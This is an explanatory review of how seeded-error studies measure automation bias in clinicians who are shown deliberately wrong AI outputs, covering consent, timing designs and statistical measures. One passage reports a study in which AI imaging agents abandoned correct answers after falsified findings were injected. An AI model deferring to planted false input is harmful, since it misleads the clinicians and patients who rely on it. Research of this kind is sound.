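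Since the wording of a warning can matter, a study meant to inform a hospital's decision should tell readers the same things about the AI that the hospital's clinicians will be told. If readers are told "this program is highly accurate," the rate at which they follow it may not apply to clinicians whose training covers its typical mistakes.

### Consent and debriefing

Readers cannot give fully informed consent when a study's purpose is kept from them. They can agree to the task, the time it takes and the use of their data, and learn the rest afterwards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception if the research is valuable enough and could not feasibly be done without it. It also requires researchers to explain the deception no later than the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data.

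This kind of deception is older than research on AI. In *Don't blink*, a study of what doctors overlook in written radiology reports, researchers gave the doctors a false reason for the study and obtained their verbal consent. They then gave them four reports, one of which contained either a passage from the television series *Doctor Who* or the results of an unrelated eye examination.

Ethics statements in seeded-error studies can be hard to interpret. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, the ethics board waived written consent, but the radiologists did consent to take part. In the aneurysm study, the board waived informed consent altogether, without specifying whether this covered the patients whose scans were reused, the radiologists who read them, or both. The patients face little risk because their treatment is long over. A radiologist could be embarrassed by the results, or harmed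 if an employer saw them, particularly when all the readers come from one department.

Debriefing also lets researchers correct what readers may have learned from the planted errors. In their third experiment, Vicente and Matute had everyone continue without the AI. People who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples of the kind it always got wrong, compared with 6% among people who had never used it. A doctor who has seen a cancer labelled benign might similarly remember the wrong lesson. Micocci and colleagues emailed their participants afterwards to explain that some of the diagnoses had been inaccurate. Going through the wrong outputs one by one would undo any harm more reliably.

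When readers know one another, a radiologist who finishes early and is debriefed immediately may reveal the deception to colleagues who are still taking part. Bernstein and colleagues collected data at one institution for 16 months and explained the deception only after the study ended.

Debriefed readers are much less useful for another study of this kind, because they know that researchers plant errors and may look for them even if the next AI is real. Alberdi and colleagues had the advantage that their readers knew the program only from a trial without deception. Vicente and Matute recruited from a large online platform and could screen out anyone who had taken part in their laboratory's earlier experiments. A hospital with six chest radiologists can't replace them so easily. For later studies, its researchers could recruit elsewhere, or tell every reader that some outputs are wrong and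 accept that this may make them more careful than usual.

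## When do readers see the AI output, and how is the bias calculated?

A radiologist who has already written down "cancer" has an answer to defend when a wrong "normal" appears on the screen. One who sees the "normal" first has nothing to defend, and may search the image less carefully. The same planted error can therefore produce different amounts of bias depending on when readers see it. Researchers mostly use three arrangements:

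- The same readers answer alone, see the AI output and immediately answer again.
- The same readers see the AI output from the start, and read the cases unaided in a separate session, usually with a washout period in between.
- Some readers work with the AI and others work without it.

### Committing to an answer first

When readers answer immediately before and after seeing the AI output, researchers can identify every changed answer and ask readers why they changed it. Little except the output can have caused the change. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when radiology residents changed a mammogram's category after seeing the AI's result, their reasons were split about equally between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed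 only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

This arrangement can't show whether an AI makes people search less, because they finish searching before the output appears. The first answer also isn't completely unaided if readers know that help is coming. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of an image on their first search when marks would follow than when they had no marks. If a less thorough first search makes readers miss more, the baseline performance is too low, and the comparison understates the harm.

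Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice also changes how people treat that advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's verdicts together with the X-ray. The other group had to record provisional answers before revealing the verdicts. The radiologists who committed first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed a provisional answer that the AI contradicted, and they rated the AI as less useful. Both groups took about the same time.

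The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its output from the start should have gained from following it more often. They were only marginally more accurate, because they also accepted more of its errors. The timing made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because the researchers favoured X-rays on which experts had disagreed and determined the ground truth by majority vote.

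Committing to an answer first therefore protects readers from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to any advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this happens because reopening a finished analysis takes effort and people are generally reluctant to reverse a decision. They also review earlier experiments with laypeople, which had mixed results. One found less reliance on wrong advice when people answered first, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third found no difference.

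Kunar compared different timings for red boxes on mammograms, in experiments much like the Warwick ones on warnings. Untrained volunteers searched for tumours, which appeared in 10% of the images. In the first experiment, the boxes appeared either with the mammogram or only if the participant asked for them after answering. Participants asked for them on 34% of the mammograms. With boxes on request, participants missed 32% of tumours and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy mammograms. With boxes from the start, they missed fewer tumours (26%) but raised more false alarms (30%). Kunar also discarded about 14% of the responses because they came within a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to have searched the image.

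In the second experiment, participants searched each mammogram first and then saw the boxes. They missed fewer tumours than when the boxes appeared immediately, and raised no more false alarms. This supports the US Food and Drug Administration's rule, which according to Kunar requires radiologists to view a mammogram without such marks before turning them on. But searching first also meant looking at every mammogram twice, and participants may have found some of the extra tumours because of the second look. Comparing them with a group that looked twice without boxes would have shown how many.

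A study in which readers record their own judgment before seeing the AI output is a fair test for a hospital that will require its clinicians to do the same. If the hospital's software shows the output with the image, such a study will probably underestimate how often wrong outputs mislead clinicians there.

### Separate sessions and separate readers

If the AI output is on the screen from the start, it can affect where readers look as well as what they conclude. The unaided answers used for comparison then have to come from a separate session, and the two sessions may differ for reasons unrelated to the AI. Readers who remember a case may repeat their earlier answer, which hides part of the AI's effect. Readers may also become more practised or more cautious by the second session, so the order of the sessions should vary between readers.

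People also give different answers to the same image on different days. Suppose a reader gets a certain kind of borderline case right 70% of the time. On two unaided readings, this reader will go from right to wrong in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of these cases, and from wrong to right equally often. These changes cancel out in the reader's average accuracy, but a researcher who counts only changes from right to wrong will record a 21% rate of harm even if the AI had no effect. A second unaided reading of the same cases would show how many of the changes are ordinary inconsistency. The problem hardly arises when readers see the AI output seconds after their first answer.

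Using different people with and without the AI removes memory and order effects. This suits written cases like those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, which a physician could easily remember for weeks. But the groups may differ in skill, as they may have in the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. Random assignment makes groups alike only on average, so small groups can still differ.

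Using separate groups also requires many more readers. If readers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, comparing two groups of ten gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. Ten readers tested under both conditions would give a margin of about 7 points, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between their two scores. To match that, each separate group would need about 33 readers. With separate groups, researchers can calculate how many more errors one group made, but not which answers changed or how many correct answers the AI overturned.

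### Two timings in one experiment

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested two timings on the same readers. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases at least a month apart, first unaided, then with AI suggestions, and then with suggestions and heatmaps. The researchers had moved 30% of the suggested categories by one step. In half of the readings with altered suggestions, the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, and in the other half they saw it after an initial reading.

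| Phase | Followed a wrong suggestion shown first | Changed a correct answer after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| AI suggestions and heatmaps | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Committing to an answer first seems to have given the radiologists almost no protection, which is hard to reconcile with the results from the veterinary radiologists. Chance could explain this, because the two-point difference has a margin of error of at least 10 points. The two columns also measure different things. The 36.1% includes any radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category without help. The 33.9% counts only correct answers that the radiologists changed, but divides them by all 180 readings, including those where the first answer was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the radiologists' unaided accuracy was 86.2% on the unaltered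 cases. If they were right equally often before seeing the altered suggestions, about 155 of their first answers were correct, and they changed 39% of those.

The heatmaps may have helped less than the table suggests, because the phase with heatmaps always came last. By then the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had spent a whole phase with a program that was often wrong. Giving half the radiologists the heatmaps in the second phase would have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of practice.

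The apparent benefit of experience is also uncertain because the groups were small. The two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong suggestions shown first in 25 of 60 answers (41.7%), and the two most experienced did so in 18 of 60 (30.0%).

### One set of readings, five results

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 readings, and the AI is wrong in 100 of them. In those 100, readers working alone are right 70 times. After seeing the wrong output, they change 25 of these correct answers to match it. They also take another look at the 30 they got wrong and correct five of them, while the other 25 stay wrong. All 50 wrong final answers match the AI's, and readers accept 90% of the AI's correct outputs.

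| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following rate | Final answers that agree with a wrong output ÷ all wrong outputs | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Excess error rate | Error rate with wrong outputs − error rate on the same cases unaided | 50% − 30% = 20 points |
| Negative consultation rate, among correct first answers | Correct answers changed to wrong ones ÷ correct first answers on cases with wrong outputs | 25 ÷ 70 = 36% |
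| Negative consultation rate, among all readings | Correct answers changed to wrong ones ÷ all readings with AI | 25 ÷ 1,000 = 2.5% |
| Acceptance contrast | Share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted | 90% − 50% = 40 points |

Someone writing a press release could truthfully say that wrong advice misled readers half the time or that the AI made one reading in 40 wrong. The excess error rate is 20 points because 25 answers got worse and five got better. It measures net harm, so it is zero whenever equal numbers of answers get worse and better, even if many answers change.

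The choice of measure can change whether an AI's false alarms look more dangerous than its misses. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the radiologists followed 86.0% of the sham AI's false alarms but only 33.0% of its misses. Subtracting their error rates without AI (51.4% and 2.7%) leaves an excess of about 35 percentage points for false alarms and 30 for misses, so the two dangers are nearly equal by this measure.

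Relative increases can also mislead. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. This increase means 13 more errors per 100 decisions if clinicians working alone are wrong half the time, but 1.3 more if they are wrong 5% of the time.

### Negative consultations in pathology

In their 2012 review of automation bias, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the computer's advice. They reasoned that a clinician who answered correctly alone evidently had the knowledge to do so. In the studies they reviewed, the rate of negative consultations ranged from 6% to 11%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* mentions a study of a diagnostic program in which clinicians switched from a correct decision to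 the program's wrong one in 6% of cases.

Rosbach and colleagues found a similar rate in pathology. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI program. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being the minimum for a type of DNA test. The 38 negative consultations made up 7% of the 560 AI-assisted readings.

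The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right, so it is a poor measure of how persuasive wrong advice is. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% in 140 readings, and the experts had been correct alone in 100 of those. The same 38 changes would then be 38% of the correct answers that wrong advice could have overturned. The agreement with Goddard's range is equally hard to interpret, because the rate depends on how often each program was wrong.

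The AI also led experts from a wrong answer to a correct one in 29 readings, fewer than the number it led from correct to wrong. Yet their estimates became more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. This can happen because an estimate can move closer to the true figure but end up on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, if the true figure is 24%, an expert who changes an estimate from 10% to 26% cuts the error from 14 points to two but goes from correct to wrong.

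There were 19 negative consultations out of 280 both with and without the countdown. Their errors averaged 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 readings per condition are too few to establish a difference. Some of the 38 negative consultations may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 26% two weeks later.

For a task with a numerical answer, researchers can also measure how far the reader moves towards the AI. The weight of advice is:

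weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert ends at 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, 1 means the expert adopted it fully, and a negative weight means the expert moved away from it. The weight is undefined if the first estimate equals the AI's, and a small gap between the two can produce very large values.

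To avoid extreme values, Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's estimate. The average was 0.51, with 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. However, this version ignores direction. If an expert starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 30% and ends at 10%, the original formula gives −1. The new one gives 10 ÷ (10 + 20), or 0.33, as though the expert had moved a third of the way towards the AI. Ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions therefore adds to the average, even for experts who ignore the AI.

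The researchers also fitted a statistical model that predicted the expert's second estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. It gave the first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44, which they interpret as a moderate pull towards the AI. Some of that 0.44 would probably appear even if the AI's figure had stayed hidden, because the expert's second estimate and the AI's both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. Only a comparison group that made the second estimate without AI could show how much of the weight reflects the AI's influence.

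### When the AI repeats the reader's own mistake

A negative consultation can happen only when the reader's initial answer is right. If the reader and the AI make the same mistake, the answer doesn't change, and neither the negative consultation rate nor the excess error rate reflects any harm. But the reader may become surer of the wrong answer and stop looking for a better one, which is called false confirmation.

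In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias in readings from the same 28 experts. They kept only readings in which the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five points off. They then separated the readings where the AI's figure was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate from the rest.

| AI's figure compared with the expert's first estimate | Weight given to the AI | Weight given to the first estimate |
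|---|---|---|
| Close, and wrong in the same direction | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| More than 15 points away | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The experts seem to have given more weight to the AI when its error was similar to theirs. But when an expert's first estimate and the AI's figure are close together, it is hard to separate their effects on the final estimate with a statistical model. For these close cases, the researchers also included only readings in which the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction. This excluded readings in which an expert saw a similar wrong figure and then moved to the correct answer, which makes the AI look more persuasive.

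The paper also describes a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk that ear infections would return. Hardly any of them revised a wrong decision after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases accounted for two-thirds of all errors. The professionals had made these errors before seeing the AI's advice, so some would have remained without it. Researchers could find out how many by giving another group the same chance to reconsider without any advice.

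### Can readers tell right outputs from wrong ones?

A reader with a high following rate may accept almost everything, or may usually distinguish good advice from bad but have faced some convincing errors. The acceptance contrast helps to separate these cases. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises an experiment by Morais and colleagues in which 19 surgeons looked at still images from robotic gallbladder operations, with mock AI overlays suggesting where to cut. The surgeons accepted 60.6% of the wrong suggestions (43 of 71) and 76.9% of the right ones, a contrast of only 16 points. Even if all the answers were independent, the true contrast could be from about 3 to 29 points.

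The surgeons correctly accepted or rejected suggestions 65.4% of the time. Together with the acceptance rates, this implies that about 160 of the suggestions they saw were right. A surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been correct 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were. That doesn't make accepting everything the better policy, because one cut in the wrong place can do more harm than several needless rejections. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of right and wrong suggestions. With equal numbers of each, accepting everything would have scored 50% and the surgeons about 58%.

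Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, describes such results with two numbers. Applied to the surgeons, *H* is the share of right suggestions they accepted and *F* is the share of wrong suggestions they accepted:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 16% into about −1. The number d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well people tell the two kinds of suggestion apart, and is 0 if they are guessing. The number c measures their general leaning toward yes or no, and is negative if they tend to say yes.

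The surgeons' d′ is 0.47, which means they could barely tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and their c is −0.50, which means they leaned towards accepting. Somebody with that d′ who was shown a right and a wrong suggestion side by side would pick the right one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. These calculations pool all the surgeons, so a few may have discriminated well. They also can't show where the surgeons would have cut without an overlay.

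The same formulas can describe diagnoses, with *H* as the share of cancers that readers catch and *F* as the share of healthy cases on which they raise a false alarm. In her first experiment, Kunar found no overall difference in d′ between boxes shown immediately and boxes shown on request, although the numbers of misses and false alarms differed.

The calculation also helps explain why, in the trial by Taib and colleagues, wrong outputs lowered sensitivity but raised specificity. On the cases the AI got wrong, the median reader working alone caught 71% of cancers and raised false alarms on 79% of healthy women. With the AI, those figures fell to 39% and 61%. If we treat the medians as one reader's results, c rises from −0.68 to 0, while d′ falls from −0.25 to −0.56. Both values of d′ are negative because the healthy cases looked more suspicious to readers than the cancers did. The larger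 change, in c, means readers became much less willing to call women back, whether because of the AI or the order of the sessions.

### Models for repeated readers and cases

Answers from the same reader tend to be alike, and so do answers about the same case. A mixed model allows for both. In a simple version, *p* is the chance that a reader gets a case wrong:

log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = baseline + effect of the wrong output + reader's adjustment + case's adjustment

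The left side is the logarithm of the odds of an error. The adjustments, which statisticians call random effects, raise or lower those odds for a particular reader or case. The model treats the readers and cases as samples from larger populations, so its margin of error accounts for how other radiologists or mammograms might have given a different result.

Rosbach and colleagues adjusted their models for differences between experts but not between images, which can make a result look too certain. All 28 experts judged the same 20 images, so one unusual image could affect 28 of the 560 readings.

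Mixed models of right and wrong answers usually report an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, when the AI output came first without heatmaps, the radiologists followed 65 wrong suggestions and resisted 115, which gives odds of 0.57. With heatmaps, they followed 32 and resisted 148, for odds of 0.22. The percentage of wrong suggestions they followed fell by about half, from 36% to 18%, but the odds ratio is 0.38.

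AuntMinnieEurope reports an odds ratio of 0.56 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.71) from the researchers' mixed model, a noticeably weaker effect than the raw counts give. The same six radiologists read the same mammograms in both phases, so adjusting for differences between readers and cases should not have weakened the effect this much. The gap may come from how the researchers set up the model, and anyone choosing between the two figures would need to know how it was set up.

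The simple model also assumes that a wrong output affects every reader equally, even though their baseline error rates can differ. To allow for the AI helping some readers and harming others, researchers have to let its effect vary by reader too.

### When help and harm cancel out

An average can hide opposite effects even in a trial with many readers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial of R2 ImageChecker in which the program had made no significant difference to the 50 readers' results. The original analysis had also found no evidence that the program affected stronger and weaker readers differently.

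They rated each of the 60 cancers by the share of readers who missed it without the program, and each reader by sensitivity + specificity − 1. The reader score is 0 for somebody who can't tell cancers from healthy cases and 1 for somebody who makes no mistakes. They then estimated how the program changed each reader's chance of catching each cancer. This change equals the chance that the program turns a miss into a catch, minus the chance that it turns a catch into a miss.

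| Readers and cancers | Sensitivity without the program | Change with the program |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, 45 easier cancers | 89.8% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 6 most skilled readers, 15 harder cancers | 40.4% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

The gain was proportionally small, at about 32 more correct decisions out of almost 2,000, while the loss was proportionally large, with about 13 of 89 decisions getting worse. The program had correctly marked most of the easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. The best readers may have missed some cancers that they would have caught alone, because the program failed to mark them.

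This is more a warning about averages than a reliable measurement. Povyakalo and colleagues call their method exploratory, and they set the boundaries between the groups after seeing where the program appeared to help and to harm. Luck may also have contributed. The six readers were classed as the most skilled partly because they did well on these cancers without the program, and people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. They caught 40.4% of the harder cancers without the program, compared with 29.3% for the other readers. If that difference was entirely luck, their sensitivity would have fallen by about 11 percentage points on a second reading even without the program.

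The researchers doubt that this affected their results much, because readers' skill scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). That argument is weak, because the six did do better on the cancers in question. Ranking the readers on one set of mammograms and measuring the program's effect on another would have avoided the problem.

An unchanged average can reveal little about how clinicians used the AI's advice. In a smaller experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 operators scanned the necks of the same five patients with an ultrasound machine that offered AI advice. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before the advice and 69.2% after it, while the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The averages would look the same if everybody had ignored the AI or if it had corrected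 some operators and misled others. The review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision for every case, which would show which had happened.

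## Does following wrong advice prove automation bias?

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025, later published in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For each case, they could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three blinded physicians scored the answers.

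| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These scores don't show how often physicians adopted a planted error. The scoring plan in *Trust or Verify?* gave only some of the points for the top diagnosis, so a physician who ranked the wrong disease first could still score fairly well.

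The gap is also an average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points corresponds to about 23 points on the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been even larger among physicians who read the errors. But physicians who spotted an error may have stopped trusting the good recommendations too, which would have lowered their scores on the unaltered cases. The gap on the altered cases would then be smaller than 23 points.

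### Harm done and help withheld

The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, defines the degree of automation bias as the difference between the two groups' scores. Because the control group had good advice, that difference includes both the harm from the errors and the loss of help from correct advice. A physician who accepted every good recommendation and rejected every bad one would still score lower with the altered advice.

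A third group working without AI would have separated the two. Without that group, the split depends on what these physicians would have scored alone, and an American trial supports two very different guesses. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it.

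| Assumed score without AI | Help withheld | Harm done |
|---|---|---|
| 74%, as in the American trial | 11 points | 12 points |
| 83%, because AI access added only two points in the American trial | 2 points | 21 points |

Both rows divide the estimated 23-point gap on the altered cases. The two trials used different physicians and cases, so neither row is a measurement. The benefit of AI advice also isn't always as small as two points. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* reviews, found that AI advice improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether the AI or the physician gave the first opinion.

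On either assumption, the planted errors did some harm, but the 14 points are a poor estimate of how much and are easy to misread. For instance, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) write in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that physicians given incorrect recommendations "lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy", which a reader could take as a comparison with working alone.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

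Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information misleads clinicians whatever its source. If a senior doctor had written the same flawed recommendations, the physicians might have done just as badly, and nobody would have called it automation bias. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a related essay in which Rodman and Zwaan argue that researchers should ask whether a clinician and an AI together reason better than the clinician alone. Qazi and colleagues did not make that comparison.

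The evidence about colleagues is less clear than the objection suggests. Zwaan was herself a researcher on an experiment about wrong suggestions from general practitioners. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues asked Dutch medical interns to diagnose six fictional patients from referral letters. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one and two made no suggestion. The researchers varied which interns saw which version of each case, and told them the purpose was to test cases for teaching.

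| Referral letter | Average accuracy | Alternative diagnoses listed |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 46% | 1.85 |
| Correct suggestion | 57% | 1.52 |
| Wrong suggestion | 51% | 1.42 |

The wrong suggestions did not lower accuracy. But with only 39 interns in this analysis, the five-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the data are compatible with a fall of ten points. Interns listed fewer alternatives after a suggestion of either kind. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that wrong clinical information lowered accuracy and drew doctors towards the suggested disease.

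Researchers can test whether AI has an effect of its own by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. Gaube and colleagues did this in their experiment with eight chest X-rays. Some of the 265 physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a "well-trained, deep-learning-based" model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions included a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Each physician saw only one label, because seeing both might have revealed the study's purpose.

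Labeling the advice as AI-generated did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy among radiologists or among physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they were not significantly better at resisting it when it was wrong. Asking clinicians whether they trust AI is therefore a poor way to learn how they use it.

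This result supports Zwaan and colleagues, but the AI label could still have made physicians modestly more likely to follow wrong advice. If about half of them saw each label, the comparison has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The researchers' follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same two kinds of label, and this time physicians rated the AI's advice higher than the human's. All of that advice was correct, so the follow-up can't show whether the label affects how physicians handle errors.

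The 2021 experiment gave each physician two wrong diagnoses, which is too few to identify a susceptible individual. About 28% of radiologists followed both, and the paper calls them susceptible. Another 28% rejected both, and the paper calls them critical. These figures imply that radiologists followed about 50% of wrong diagnoses overall. If each of them had tossed a coin for each diagnosis, 25% would have followed both and 25% would have rejected both. The other physicians followed about 62% of wrong diagnoses. For them, the same calculation gives 39% following both and 14% rejecting both, compared with 42% and 17% in the data.

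Even if the label has no effect, AI can change how much bad advice clinicians receive, and when. Gaube et al. point out that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves. A program can comment on every case, unasked, before the doctor has formed a view. An experiment deliberately removes this difference when it presents Dr. Johnson's opinion in the same box and at the same moment as the AI's, so it tests the effect of the name but not the effect of installing the software.

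Researchers who change both the named source of a finding and the way it is delivered can't separate the two effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a test that changed both, though with AI agents instead of clinicians. The strongest model abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when a false finding was presented as a quotation from a radiologist, and in 1 of 13 when it was presented as data from a software tool. The difference could come from the radiologist's authority or the form of the message. Roy and colleagues suggest adding the two missing combinations, a radiologist's finding delivered through the tool and the tool's finding delivered as a quotation.

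### When is it sensible to follow the AI?

So far the argument has assumed that following wrong advice is a mistake in reasoning. It need not be, because a clinician can't know in advance which outputs are wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the clinician is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

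- The AI is right and the clinician wrong in 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, of all cases.
- The clinician is right and the AI wrong in 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, of all cases.

The AI is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. A clinician who knew nothing else would do best to follow it every time, and would still be wrong in 31% of disagreements. The answer changes if researchers lower the AI's accuracy by planting errors:

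| Accuracy of the AI | Chance that the AI is right when it disagrees with this clinician |
|---|---|
| 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |

The sham AI in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues was right on 70% of the mammograms that followed the ten-case introduction. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the altered advice was right on about half the cases. Neither task was a simple yes-or-no question, so the table is only a rough guide to them. But readers who arrived with a habit suited to an AI that is right 90% of the time would have kept following the advice, which seemed reasonable because the researchers hadn't told them it was now less accurate. In this way, planted errors can make a sensible habit count as automation bias.

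Whether following the AI is sensible also depends on the reader's own accuracy. If a reader is right only 60% of the time, an AI that is right 70% of the time is still the better guide, because it is right in 61% of their disagreements. Some of the inexperienced readers in the mammography study may have been in this position, but this can't be checked because the study had no unaided reads.

Whether clinicians and models err independently matters less to the conclusion than one might expect. Software and people tend to fail on the same difficult cases, as Alberdi and colleagues showed in mammography experiments, and Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure this overlap before they adopt a language model. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.7%.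 When the clinician and model disagree, the model is right in 8 of every 14 cases, or 57%, compared with the 56% expected if their errors were independent and their accuracies unchanged.

When the AI and the clinician make the same error, they agree, so each has the same number of errors removed from the disagreements. This makes the more accurate of the two right in a larger share of the disagreements that remain. However their errors overlap, if the clinician is right 80% of the time, a 90% accurate AI will be right in at least 67% of disagreements and a 70% accurate AI in at most 40%.

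Even when the AI is probably right, a radiologist may have good reason to overrule it, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose missing a cancer is ten times as bad as calling back a healthy woman. A radiologist should then call a woman back if her chance of cancer exceeds one in 11, or about 9%. In a test set where half the women have cancer, a woman whom the 80% reader finds suspicious and the 90% AI calls normal has a 31% chance of cancer, so the radiologist should call her back. With five cancers per 1,000 women, as in screening, and the same error rates on healthy and diseased cases, her chance would be only about 0.2%, well below the threshold. A study with an enriched test set can therefore count it as an error when readers accept a "normal" that they would have good reason to accept in the clinic.

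### Following too little

A study that counts only the AI errors readers accept would give a perfect score to a clinician who ignored the AI completely. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors used AI assistance to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. These cases made up almost two-thirds of their wrong diagnoses.

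The study of dermatology physicians by Chanda and colleagues allows a comparison between following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the model's answer was right, but not both. The model was right in 171 of these and the physician in 48. Physicians adopted the model's correct answer in 110 of the 171 (64.3%) and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 (64.6%), so they got 141 of the 219 right (64%). They would have got 78% right by always following the model, and about 54% by following it just as often but at random.

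The physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but would have done better by deferring more. Chanda and colleagues describe their behaviour as "discriminating rather than indiscriminate deference", and say that automation bias would have meant following nearly all of the model's advice, right or wrong. This is a very strict standard, because a person can rely too readily on an AI in some cases without doing so in all of them.

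Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two faults that a following rate combines. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. The person over-relies if this share is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. Someone can also follow the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker but in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Telling people how accurate the AI is might correct the overall share, but it won't by itself help them recognise which outputs to reject.

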